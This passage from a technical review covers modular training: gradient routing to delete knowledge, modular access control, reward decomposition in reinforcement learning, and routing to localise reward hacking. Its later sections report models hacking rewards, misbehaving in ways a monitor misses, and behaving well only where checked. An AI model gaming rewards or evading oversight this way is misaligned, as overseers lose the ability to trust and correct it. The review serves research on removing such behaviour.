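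The researchers then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. The routed model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps, the weakly filtered one took 325, and a model treated with RMU took 50. Part of the routed model's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general performance. A weakly filtered model stopped early, at the same general performance, recovered similarly in the later stages of retraining.

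Even before the deletion, the reserved parameters did not hold much biology. The routed model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. When biology articles could also update some of the shared parameters, this penalty was only 30% before the deletion and rose to 88% after it, close to the 95% with filtering.

### One model in place of several

A developer who only wants to remove biology does not need a good biology module. But a developer might also want to give some users a model with specialist knowledge and others a model without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this purpose. The feedforward part of each layer has a large core, E₁, and a small module, Eᵢ, for each specialist domain. Its output is

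h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The label of a training batch determines what is active and what learns:

- On a batch from specialist domain i, the core and module i are active. The module always learns, while the core and the other shared parameters learn only with probability p_as.
- On a general batch, the core and the other shared parameters always learn. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns.

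Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio instead of a loss. Loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the same difference in loss can stand for very different amounts of training. For each domain, they fit a curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the loss of an ordinary model after s steps of training on all the data. The compute ratio of another model is

CR = L⁻¹(that model's loss) / L⁻¹(the ordinary model's final loss),

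where L⁻¹ gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had matched the other model's loss by step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ideal is 1 or more on the domains a developer keeps and 0 on those it removes. Even a model that has never trained on a domain scores well above 0, though, because general text teaches much of what it takes to predict specialist text.

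Both probabilities involve a trade-off. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose modules were off. With p_cr at 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been active on them during training. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. With p_cr at 1, the core never trained without a module, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

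The main test on stories used a model with 26 million parameters and 48 topics, four of which had modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained only on the 44 general topics and four that each added one specialist topic. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Here the frozen model had trained only on the general topics, and each adapter learned one specialist topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions about a topic.

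| Compute ratio (Roland and colleagues) | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

One GRAM model came close to matching all five filtered models, both before and after retraining. It still scored 0.77 on the removed topics, but filtered models scored about the same on topics they had not been trained on. LoRA scored lower on removed topics, but this is not clearly an advantage because it was also worse at general stories. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the stories.

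### Real text and larger models

The next test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens from each of four specialist domains (a programming language and three technical subjects). GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on general text, kept domains and removed domains, with a fifth of the compute that filtering needed for its five models. Retraining on half a million tokens from a removed domain undid most of MaxEnt's effect, but not GRAM's or LoRA's.

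Four modules allow 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate model for each. GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once. With all four on, GRAM was as good at one of the technical subjects as with that subject's module alone, although it had never trained on a labelled batch with more than one module active. Switching on all four LoRA adapters lowered performance in every domain. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. In a smaller model, GRAM gave similar results whether its modules were small networks or LoRA-style adapters, so the training procedure seems to matter more than the form of the module.

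The methods also differed when half of the data had no labels. For filtering and LoRA, the researchers treated unlabelled text as general. In GRAM, every module was active on unlabelled text, and all parameters learned from it. In models with 400 million parameters, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower than theirs (0.96 against 0.99). Absorption would explain these results, but the researchers have not tested this directly.

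To get this result, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of an ordinary layer's width to 1.25%. They tested the model only with all its modules removed, so the experiment shows that the knowledge left the core, but not that each domain went to its own module. A developer who wanted to switch on one domain at a time would need to know both.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering, larger models had lower compute ratios on removed domains and recovered less when retrained. They recovered less partly because the amount of text for retraining stayed the same while the amount for training grew. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the kept domain was above the trend, which they attribute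 to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

In models with 200 million parameters, keeping each module's gradients separate from those of other batches raised GRAM's compute ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11.

The trend in removal is also measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. They are further behind what they would have achieved with the specialist data.

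### Labels and their errors

Gradient routing requires someone to choose the domains before training and label at least part of the data. A developer who later wants to remove a different subject has no module for it. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes a method that sorts the training data into clusters by meaning, so no one has to choose domains by hand. A small router is trained to send most of each cluster's gradient to one block of parameters. The researchers then apply existing removal methods only to the block that holds the unwanted example, and report less damage to the rest of the model. But these clusters may not match the subjects a developer wants to control.

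Separation also reduces performance, by an amount that depends on how much the trainer separates. When Roland and colleagues gave between 4 and 20 story topics their own modules, with a fifth of the training text divided among them, the compute ratio on general stories was about 0.88 regardless of the number of topics. The filtered Wikipedia models showed that some loss of performance may be unavoidable with any method when two subjects are entangled.

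All the language models in these removal tests were pretrained only to predict text, whereas developers later train commercial models to follow instructions. Nobody yet knows whether this later training would keep the knowledge separate or spread it again. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used GRAM in its production models. Most of the evidence is also based on losses on text rather than performance on practical tasks. Deleting knowledge does not help if a user supplies it in the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share with filtering.

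The successes with missing labels may also depend on which labels are missing. If a labeller misses half of the examples at random, the labelled half resembles the rest, and the reserved region can learn features that work for both. If it always misses one kind of example, the region has no labelled examples of that kind to learn from. The Wikipedia classifier's mistakes were probably not random, but the researchers did not control them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built systematic blind spots into their labellers. They added modules to frozen pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. In their smallest models, removing the reserved module also suppressed forms of the unwanted behaviour that the labeller always missed.

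## Giving each part of the reward its own learner

In gradient routing, the label on each example determines which parameters that example updates. In reinforcement learning the reward can supply the labels, because it often comes from several sources. A game may give points for eating fruit and take points away for touching a ghost. A trainer can record the two amounts separately and train one learner on each.

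### Why the values add up

Let the reward at each step be a sum of n terms, let rᵢ be the amount from term i, and let Qᵢ be the action value of that term alone. As with the points for naming two digits, the total action value for a fixed policy splits into one part per term, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Suppose γ is 0.9, and an action leads to a fruit worth 1 point two steps later but carries a 5% risk of losing 10 points to a ghost one step later. The fruit term is worth 0.81 and the ghost term −0.45, so the action is worth 0.36. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if the reward terms are weighted, their values add up with the same weights. The equation holds for any division of the reward, as long as every Qᵢ refers to the same policy.

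In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent on this equation. Each learner has its own reward and sends a central arbitrator its value for every possible action. The arbitrator adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Unlike a vote, this takes into account how strongly each learner prefers an action. If two learners prefer left by 0.1 each and a third prefers right by 5, the agent goes right, even though most of the learners prefer left.

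### How an agent can wait forever

The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so each learner needs an assumption about later actions. In Q-learning, a standard method, a learner assumes that the agent will next take the best action for that learner's own reward:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′.

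For example, suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 can go left, go right or wait. Going left gives learner 1 a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right does the same for learner 2. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the agent where it was. Learner 1 values left at 1, right at 0 and waiting at 0.9, because its value for waiting is calculated as if the agent will go left on the next step. Learner 2 also values waiting at 0.9, calculated as if the agent will go right. The values for waiting add up to 1.8, compared with 1 for either move, so the agent waits. The values are the same at every step, so it waits forever.

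*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, waiting is worth γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent never moves if this exceeds the larger reward. This happens at any discount above 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and above 0.75 when they are 1 and 3. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting scores strictly higher than moving. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the name "illusion of control" for the mistaken assumption behind it.

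The problem also occurs in mazes. Suppose an agent stands against a wall, and three fruits are each two moves away in different directions. A step towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two. With a discount of 0.9, the summed value of such a step is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, but the summed value of walking into the wall is 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent keeps doing that.

### Evaluating the policy that the agent follows

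The repair is for every learner to use the same next action, the one that the arbitrator would choose:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) ],

where a* is the action with the highest summed value in s′. This resembles Sarsa, a method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. Adding these equations over all the learners gives the ordinary Q-learning equation for the whole reward, so the agent can reach the best overall policy. Russell and Zimdars obtained this result with Sarsa learners, and found that separate Q-learning leads to worse behaviour overall.

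In the waiting example, suppose both learners start from their mistaken values of 0.9 and each update fully replaces the old value. The arbitrator's next action is to wait, so each learner's new value for waiting is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and after six updates it is 0.96, which is below 1, so the agent moves. If the agent settles on moving left, learner 1's value for waiting is 0.9 and learner 2's is 0.

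A learner can also assume that all later actions will be random. Its value W for waiting then satisfies W = 0.9 × (1 + 0 + W)/3, so W is about 0.43.

| Assumption about later actions | Summed value of left | Summed value of right | Summed value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner gets its own best action | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The agent follows the joint policy, which goes left | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
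| The agent acts at random | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

The joint policy gives the right values but makes the learners depend on one another. Suppose the reward for going right rises from 1 to 2. The agent now goes right, so learner 1's value for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0, although none of its own rewards have changed. Under either of the other two assumptions, learner 1's values would stay the same.

Learner 1 therefore needs information about learner 2's reward to predict its own. Laroche and colleagues prove that the joint policy becomes optimal if every learner receives the full state. If each learner receives only the part of the state that affects its own reward, it can only estimate the joint action, and the proof no longer applies. But small, separate inputs are a major reason to use separate learners.

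When each term of the reward has its own learner and the joint policy has settled, each term's value equals the reward the agent can expect from that term under that policy. It does not measure how much of that reward the agent could get if it pursued nothing else. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) conclude in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that a single term's value has no meaning of its own in such a system, which is too strong once the joint policy has settled.

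### Fruit, ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man

Several early experiments gave up some optimality to keep each learner's input small. In *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used Pac-Boy, a maze game with about 10²⁸ states. Each of 75 positions has an even chance of containing a fruit worth 1 point, and the agent loses 10 points for touching either of two ghosts. The researchers gave each fruit position a learner that received only the agent's position, which has 76 possibilities. Each ghost had a learner that also received the ghost's position, for 5,776 combinations. With so few possible inputs, each learner could store its values in a table.

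The learners came close to the best possible score and did much better than deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks trained by Q-learning on the whole reward. Each learner assumed that the agent would take that learner's best action next, but the discount factor was only 0.4, so later rewards counted for little. When Laroche and colleagues raised it to 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near.

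A low discount avoids this but makes distant rewards almost disappear. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value with a discount of 0.9, but only 0.01% with 0.4. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, learners that evaluated the joint policy with a discount of 0.9 did better than those with the low discount, even when the noise for the 0.9 learners had 100 times the variance. The joint-policy learners learned well in this game despite receiving only part of the state. Learners that assumed future actions would be random rarely finished all the fruit, because random moves near a ghost are dangerous.

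The Hybrid Reward Architecture applies the same idea to neural networks. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) first tested it in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* on a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible fruit positions, five of them filled in each game. The network had one shared hidden layer of 250 units and a group of outputs for each position, and a fixed final layer added the groups together. The comparison network was identical but was trained with one loss on the total instead of a separate loss for each group.

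The separate losses clearly improved performance. Performance improved further when the researchers also restricted each group to the agent's position and the group's own fruit, but the same restriction made the comparison network worse, so a modular architecture alone was not enough to produce the gain. With a loss on the total, one group can make up for another's error, much as a combined error makes experts in a mixture cooperate instead of specialising.

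The best-known test used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The program gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward term. It learned almost 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location with actions chosen at random.

| Method | Score from a fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
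| A3C, a standard method, with objects in separate input channels | 2,423 | 589 |

These scores came from about 150 million frames of play, compared with 800 million for A3C. But the researchers supplied a great deal of knowledge by hand. They extracted the objects from the screen, added a penalty for touching ghosts and designed terms to encourage exploration. The value functions were again tables, so we can't infer from the game result how a neural network would organise itself.

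Adding the values also caused trouble in an early version. The score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the ghost terms outweighed the few pellets left near the end of a level. The researchers had to rescale the terms that produced points. More generally, a minor goal with large rewards can override a more important one. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem and proposes transforming the terms before adding them, so that the more important goals take priority.

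Separate learners can also control different levels of a task. In *Separation of Concerns*, one learner watched the whole screen of a ball-catching game and suggested moves to another, which saw only the area around the paddle. The second learner received a small bonus for following the suggestions. On the largest screen, the pair learned the game within 200 training periods, while a single network learned almost nothing in 800. With no bonus, the second learner ignored the suggestions and missed distant balls. With a large bonus, it followed them too closely and overshot.

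### Four bodily needs

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared separate networks with a single network of the same size. They simulated an agent with four needs, comparable to hunger or thirst, on a grid with a different resource concentrated at each corner. The agent received its four internal levels, one for each need, and the resource levels in the three-by-three area around it. Each internal level rose when the agent stood near the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 per step. All four started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. The agent had one continuous life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

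The modular agent had four networks, one for each need, with hidden layers of 500 units. The comparison agent had one network with layers of 1,024 units. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters. Each of the four networks received all the inputs but only its own reward, and the modular agent chose the action with the highest value summed across the four. The researchers tuned the discount for the single network, found that 0.5 worked best, and used it for both agents.

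To measure how much exploration each agent needed, Dulberg and colleagues made it act at random at first, then reduced the share of random actions to 1% over 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods. The modular agent did as well with a period of 1 step as the best single networks did with any period. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. While the agent seeks water, for example, the network for food learns about places that seeking food would not have led the agent to visit.

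The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network first overshot its targets. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three needs near their targets, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of this last difference. If dᵢ is the distance of need i from its target, the single network's reward is the fall in

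D = √( d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴ ).

Each separate network's reward is the decrease in √(dᵢ⁴) = dᵢ². These four rewards do not add up to the single network's reward, so the two agents have different objectives as well as different structures.

If the last three needs are at their targets and the first moves from a distance of 1 to 0, both agents receive a reward of 1. If the fourth need is instead fixed at 20, d₄ is 15 and d₄⁴ is 50,625, so the same improvement in the first need lowers D only from 225.0022 to 225. With this formula, the single network's reward falls to 0.0022, about 450 times smaller, while the modular agent still receives 1. Training a single network on d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² would show how much of the modular agent's robustness comes from its structure.

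A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better with changes, and they kept their needs balanced as the number of needs grew. According to the supporting analysis, the last two advantages come from the built-in exploration and more efficient representations.

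### Finding terms in an undivided reward

Often a trainer has only the total reward. In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh (2019) trained a network to divide it into terms that an agent can collect separately. Let Uᵢⱼ be the amount of term i that the agent collects when it follows the best policy for term j. The network tries to maximise

J = Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢⱼ.

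The first sum is large when each policy collects a lot of its own reward term, and the second is small when each policy collects little of the other terms.

Suppose an agent has time to reach only one of two apples, each worth 1. If each apple's reward is a separate term, each policy collects 1 of its own term and 0 of the other, so J = 2 − 0 = 2. If each term contains half of each apple's reward, each policy collects 0.5 of both terms, so J = 1 − 1 = 0. If the first term contains the reward for both apples and the second is empty, J is at most 1. The method therefore favours one apple per term.

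Grimm and Singh tried this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With two terms, the network split the grid into halves, and with four it gave each corner its own term. But in some runs, one or more terms became empty early in training and stayed empty, much as experts in a mixture can go unused. They reduced the problem by giving extra weight to the term with the lowest value, and they kept the best of four runs for each experiment.

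On three Atari games, the network assigned nearly all of each reward to a single term, scoring between 0.94 and 0.995 on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete assignment). The terms mostly corresponded to different areas of the screen. Grimm and Singh prove that terms that are easy to collect separately must have policies that visit different states, so it is natural for the terms to divide by place. This division need not match the skills involved, since collecting fruit on the left and on the right can require the same skill.

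The method also has to restart the environment from chosen states to compare policies, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removes this requirement and uses the terms it finds to improve one agent's policy.

In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023) learned parts of the reward that the agent can recombine for new tasks. Each module k computes a feature φₖ, such as whether the agent has just picked up a certain kind of object. The task is a list of weights w, and the reward is the sum of wₖφₖ. The module also predicts its successor feature ψₖ, the discounted total of φₖ to expect from now on, so that

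Q(s, a) = Σ wₖψₖ(s, a).

Suppose the predictions for an action are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for four kinds of object. If the task is to collect the second and fourth kinds and avoid the others, the weights are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the action is worth 1.1. The agent repeats this calculation for each action under each policy it learned in training, then takes the action with the highest value.

The agent trained on one kind of object at a time and then had to handle combinations. The modules did about as well as a system with features designed by hand. On the task of collecting all four kinds, the modules' error in predicting the reward was 0.01, compared with 2.55 for a single network that learned its own features. When Carvalho and colleagues let one function combine the states of all the modules, performance on new combinations dropped sharply. The modules shared the parameters that computed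 the features, so the researchers suggest that separate inputs mattered more than separate parameters.

The advantage did not extend to a game that combined monsters, traps and poor visibility, where modular and single-network successor features did about equally well. The modules learned their own features, but the training tasks determined much of how the work was divided, because each task rewarded a single kind of object and each module received only its own part of the task's weights.

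### Keeping the credit separate

Even when modules are separate, the signal that trains one may depend on the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) considers modules that each control one decision and argues that a learning method should be able to change one decision without disturbing the rest. It therefore requires the training signals for different decisions to share as little information as possible.

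Suppose an agent has learned three decisions that together earn a reward of 1, and a new task changes only the correct third decision. The old decisions now earn 0. Policy-gradient methods make each decision more or less likely according to the reward for the whole episode, so in the simplest version all three become less likely, although two were right. A method that learns values one step at a time compares the first decision's value with the value of the state it led to. Both are still 1, so the first decision does not change. At first, only the third decision's value changes, and the agent may switch to the correct third decision before the lower value spreads back to the other two.

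The paper proves that certain one-step value methods keep the signals independent if no decision recurs within a sequence, and that policy-gradient methods do not. In its experiments, the value methods needed less data when a new task changed only a few decisions.

Learners with separate rewards depend on each other in a similar way when they evaluate the joint policy, because one learner's reward can change the action that another uses in its update. Other kinds of interference are easier to remove. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses traces, which are records of recent actions that allow a reward to update several earlier values at once. A trace fades when the next observation is hard to predict. If one part of the environment is perfectly predictable and another depends on a coin flip at each step, a trace based on the whole observation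 halves every step and falls to about 3% after five steps. The method gives each reward term its own trace, based only on the part of the state that determines that term, so the coin flips do not weaken the trace for the predictable part.

### What the learners represent

In all these systems, designers built the separate learners, and the parts of the reward determine what each one learns. The systems' scores show that this division can be useful, but not that separate reward terms cause a network to divide itself. Some divisions of a reward also don't correspond to sub-tasks. For example, Fatemi and Tavakoli split rewards by size or sign, and even give several learners copies of the same reward.

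Learning a separate value for each reward term can help explain an agent's choices. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains one network per term, so an observer can check which term made a robot prefer one action to another. This explains the trade-off between terms, but not how any network computed its value.

Dulberg and colleagues' four networks may also represent some of the same information. Each receives all four resource maps, and the map of one resource can serve as a landmark for finding another. The food network might therefore represent the location of water even though water never affects its reward. Researchers could test this by freezing the food network and training a new output layer to read the water map from its activity. They could also change only the water map and see whether the network's values for food change.

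The comparison is also uneven because the modular agent receives four separate rewards at each step, while the single network receives one combined number. A single network with four outputs, each trained on the reward for one need, would get the same feedback. In van Seijen and colleagues' fruit task, separate losses improved performance even though all ten groups of outputs shared a hidden layer, so more detailed feedback can raise scores without separate networks.

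## Sending different rewards to different parts of one policy

In 2025, researchers who had worked on gradient routing proposed a way to separate the effects of different reward terms within a single policy, without giving each term its own learner. The trainer masks the policy's updates according to the reward term that produced them, so that each term shapes its own part of the network. The researchers hoped that different motivations would form in different parts, where a developer could adjust or delete one of them.

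### Masking by reward term

The proposal modifies the policy-gradient update. Let Gᵢ be the discounted total of reward term i from the current step onwards, π(a | s; θ) the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and η the step size. Masking by reward term gives the update

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ Gᵢ ( mᵢ ⊙ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ).

The mask mᵢ is 1 for the parameters that term i may change and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Without the masks, this is the ordinary update.

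Suppose a policy has two parameters, u and v, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u+v)). One reward term gives 1 point for going left, the other gives 1 point for going right, and both parameters start at 0. The total is 1 point either way, so ordinary training changes neither parameter on average. But if the first term updates only u and the second only v, u rises and v falls at the same rate, so the agent still goes left half the time. Once u is 2 and v is −2, deleting v makes the agent go left 88% of the time, and deleting u makes it go right 88% of the time.

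Separate learners would also end up with one preference each, but here one network computes one policy, and two terms can share any parameters that neither mask blocks. The reward also stays the same, with the agent earning both terms throughout training, and the developer decides afterwards which part to keep. One risk in the example is that nothing stops u and v from growing as the two parts oppose each other more strongly. The researchers left open whether such updates settle into a stable state.

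The intended use is for rewards that a trainer can observe only some of the time. For example, an assistant's reward might be the sum of terms for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the trainer might be able to judge honesty only on easy questions. Penalising the misbehaviour that a trainer detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways that go undetected. Masking uses the same detections only to decide which parts of the model to update.

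### Two squares in a grid

Cloud and colleagues had already tried a simple version in 2024, with a network of 273,000 parameters. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with two target squares, a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either one or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, not the ghost. In each episode, chance determines whether each target has a label. If the agent reaches an unlabelled target, the trainer doesn't learn which kind it was. But the agent can see which targets have labels, so it could learn to behave well only where the trainer can check.

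The policy had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on a labelled diamond, the diamond expert was the only expert that learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Labelled ghosts trained the ghost expert in the same way. All other episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use the diamond expert alone.

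With 1% labelling, the diamond expert still learned a useful policy and did better than both baselines. With 5% labelling, when about 90% of grids had no labelled target, it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much labelling.

One baseline trained on every episode, with a reward of −1 for reaching a labelled ghost and +1 for reaching any other target. It learned to avoid labelled ghosts and go to nearby unlabelled ones. The other baseline trained only on episodes that ended on a labelled target, and it failed to learn the task. An agent trained on equally few episodes, chosen with full knowledge of the outcomes, did eventually learn, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. The second baseline presumably had too little practice in grids without labels. Both baselines scored better with more labelling, but largely because more of the test grids then had labels.

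The grid is an easy case for routing. Each episode ended on at most one target, so the trainer never had to divide the credit for an action between two rewards. The diamond expert could also act as a complete policy by itself. Cloud and colleagues point out that, in general, what remains of a network after a deletion may not produce sensible behaviour.

### Two sets of neurons in a language model

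Ward and colleagues published Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT) in October 2026. It applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. A monitor flags some attempts that contain hacking but always misses certain kinds. The pretrained model stays frozen, and each of its feedforward layers gains two equal sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to remove after training.

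| Attempt | Active during the attempt | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both sets | Both sets |
| Flagged | Both sets | Removable set only, at double strength |
| Separate training | Kept set only | Kept set only |

The separate training, ideally on tasks that offer no opportunity for hacking, prepares the kept set to work alone. The doubling makes up for the blocked update to the kept set. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged behaviour less than other behaviour, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

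GRAFT is based on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt receives an advantage,

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Flagged attempts tend to earn high rewards, which distorts the comparison for the rest. Suppose the monitor flags two of four attempts, which both earn 1, and the other two earn 1 and 0. The group's mean is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged attempts score 0.25 and −0.75. Only these two train the kept set, and on balance they would push it away from the answers it was learning from.

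GRAFT therefore takes the mean over unflagged attempts only. In the example this mean is 0.5, and the two attempts have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. No attempt's reward changes, and in theory subtracting a different mean doesn't alter what a policy learns on average, though in practice this holds only approximately. If the monitor flags all but one attempt in a group, the remaining attempt is compared only with itself, so its advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it.

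Ward and colleagues also had to change the optimiser. Adam, a standard choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Suppose the monitor flags half of the attempts, and each attempt would produce a gradient of 1 without routing. After routing, the average gradient is 0.5 in the kept set and 1.5 in the removable set. Adam would divide the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both sets would move by the same amount. GRAFT instead bases its estimate on the gradients before routing, which are 1 in both sets, so the updates stay at 0.5 and 1.5.

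LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than sets of added neurons did. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add their changes to the same weight matrix. If each could change the matrix freely, every unrouted attempt would give both exactly the same gradient, and they would learn the same things. Roland and colleagues saw no such difference between adapters and neurons when they routed text during pretraining.

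### Results with 8 billion parameters

The largest reinforcement learning test used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the two sets of neurons together added 0.7% to its size. The model had to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target and return the answer as code. Three kinds of hacking were possible, and the monitor detected only one. The separate training used ordinary programming problems.

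Before removal, the trained model hacked in up to 38% of attempts. After removal, it hacked in 1.6% on average, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning began. On a version of the task that made hacking impossible, the researchers report a solve rate about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, but their appendix lists task performance of 79.2% and 60.2%, a gap of 19 points.

The controls show that routing mattered. When the researchers trained the same two sets of neurons without routing and then deleted one, the model solved as many problems but still hacked in about 22% of attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model hacked in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor flagged none of these hacks. Without any intervention, it hacked in most attempts, and two of the three training runs collapsed. Training on the separate programming problems alone did not teach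 the model to hack, but it raised the solve rate only slightly.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that adds a request or permission for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt during training and removes that text afterwards. It reduced hacking less than GRAFT in the main test, but the two methods gave about the same results when only half of the problems allowed hacking.

This test provides little evidence about whether removal can delete behaviour that the monitor misses, because there was almost none to delete. The undetected kinds of hacking never spread during GRAFT's training, probably because the model was already earning the reward through the detected kind.

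Tests on other programming problems give better evidence that the removable set learned something broader. On one set of problems in a similar format, the full model hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after removal. Most of the full model's hacks took a form that had been impossible in training. But in four of five versions with less similar prompts, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, and removal lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

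### Smaller models, and where removal failed

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six small environments. Each environment rewards a simple task, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or naming a city's country, and an unwanted habit, such as using filler words or flattery. The habit earns extra reward on only half of the prompts, and the monitor detects only some forms of it.

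In some of these environments, the full model kept producing undetected forms of the habit throughout training, so they do test whether removal can delete what the monitor misses. Deleting the removable set reduced both detected and undetected forms to low levels. Penalising flagged attempts, or leaving them out of training, eliminated little except the detected forms. But the monitor also influenced the reward somewhat under GRAFT here, because the separate training, which made up a fifth of all attempts, used the same environments with a penalty for flagged attempts.

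Without that separate training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. In the 8-billion-parameter test, leaving it out had made no significant difference. The researchers also made the monitor miss some of the attempts it could normally detect. Even when it caught only a tenth of those attempts, GRAFT led to less of the unwanted habit than penalties did, but the model was often worse at the intended task. Unflagged attempts update both sets, so some of the skill may go into the removable set and be lost when that set is removed.

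Removal failed in one case. When the researchers swapped which forms of the habit the monitor could detect in the addition environment, the model still showed the habit in about 60% of attempts after removal. At the start of training, only about a fifth of the cases would have been detectable after the swap, so the removable set had few examples to learn from.

In a harder version of the sorting task, the model showed the habit on every prompt and never tried to sort. Routing could not help because the kept set had no examples of the intended behaviour to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

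### A supervised test with 32 billion parameters

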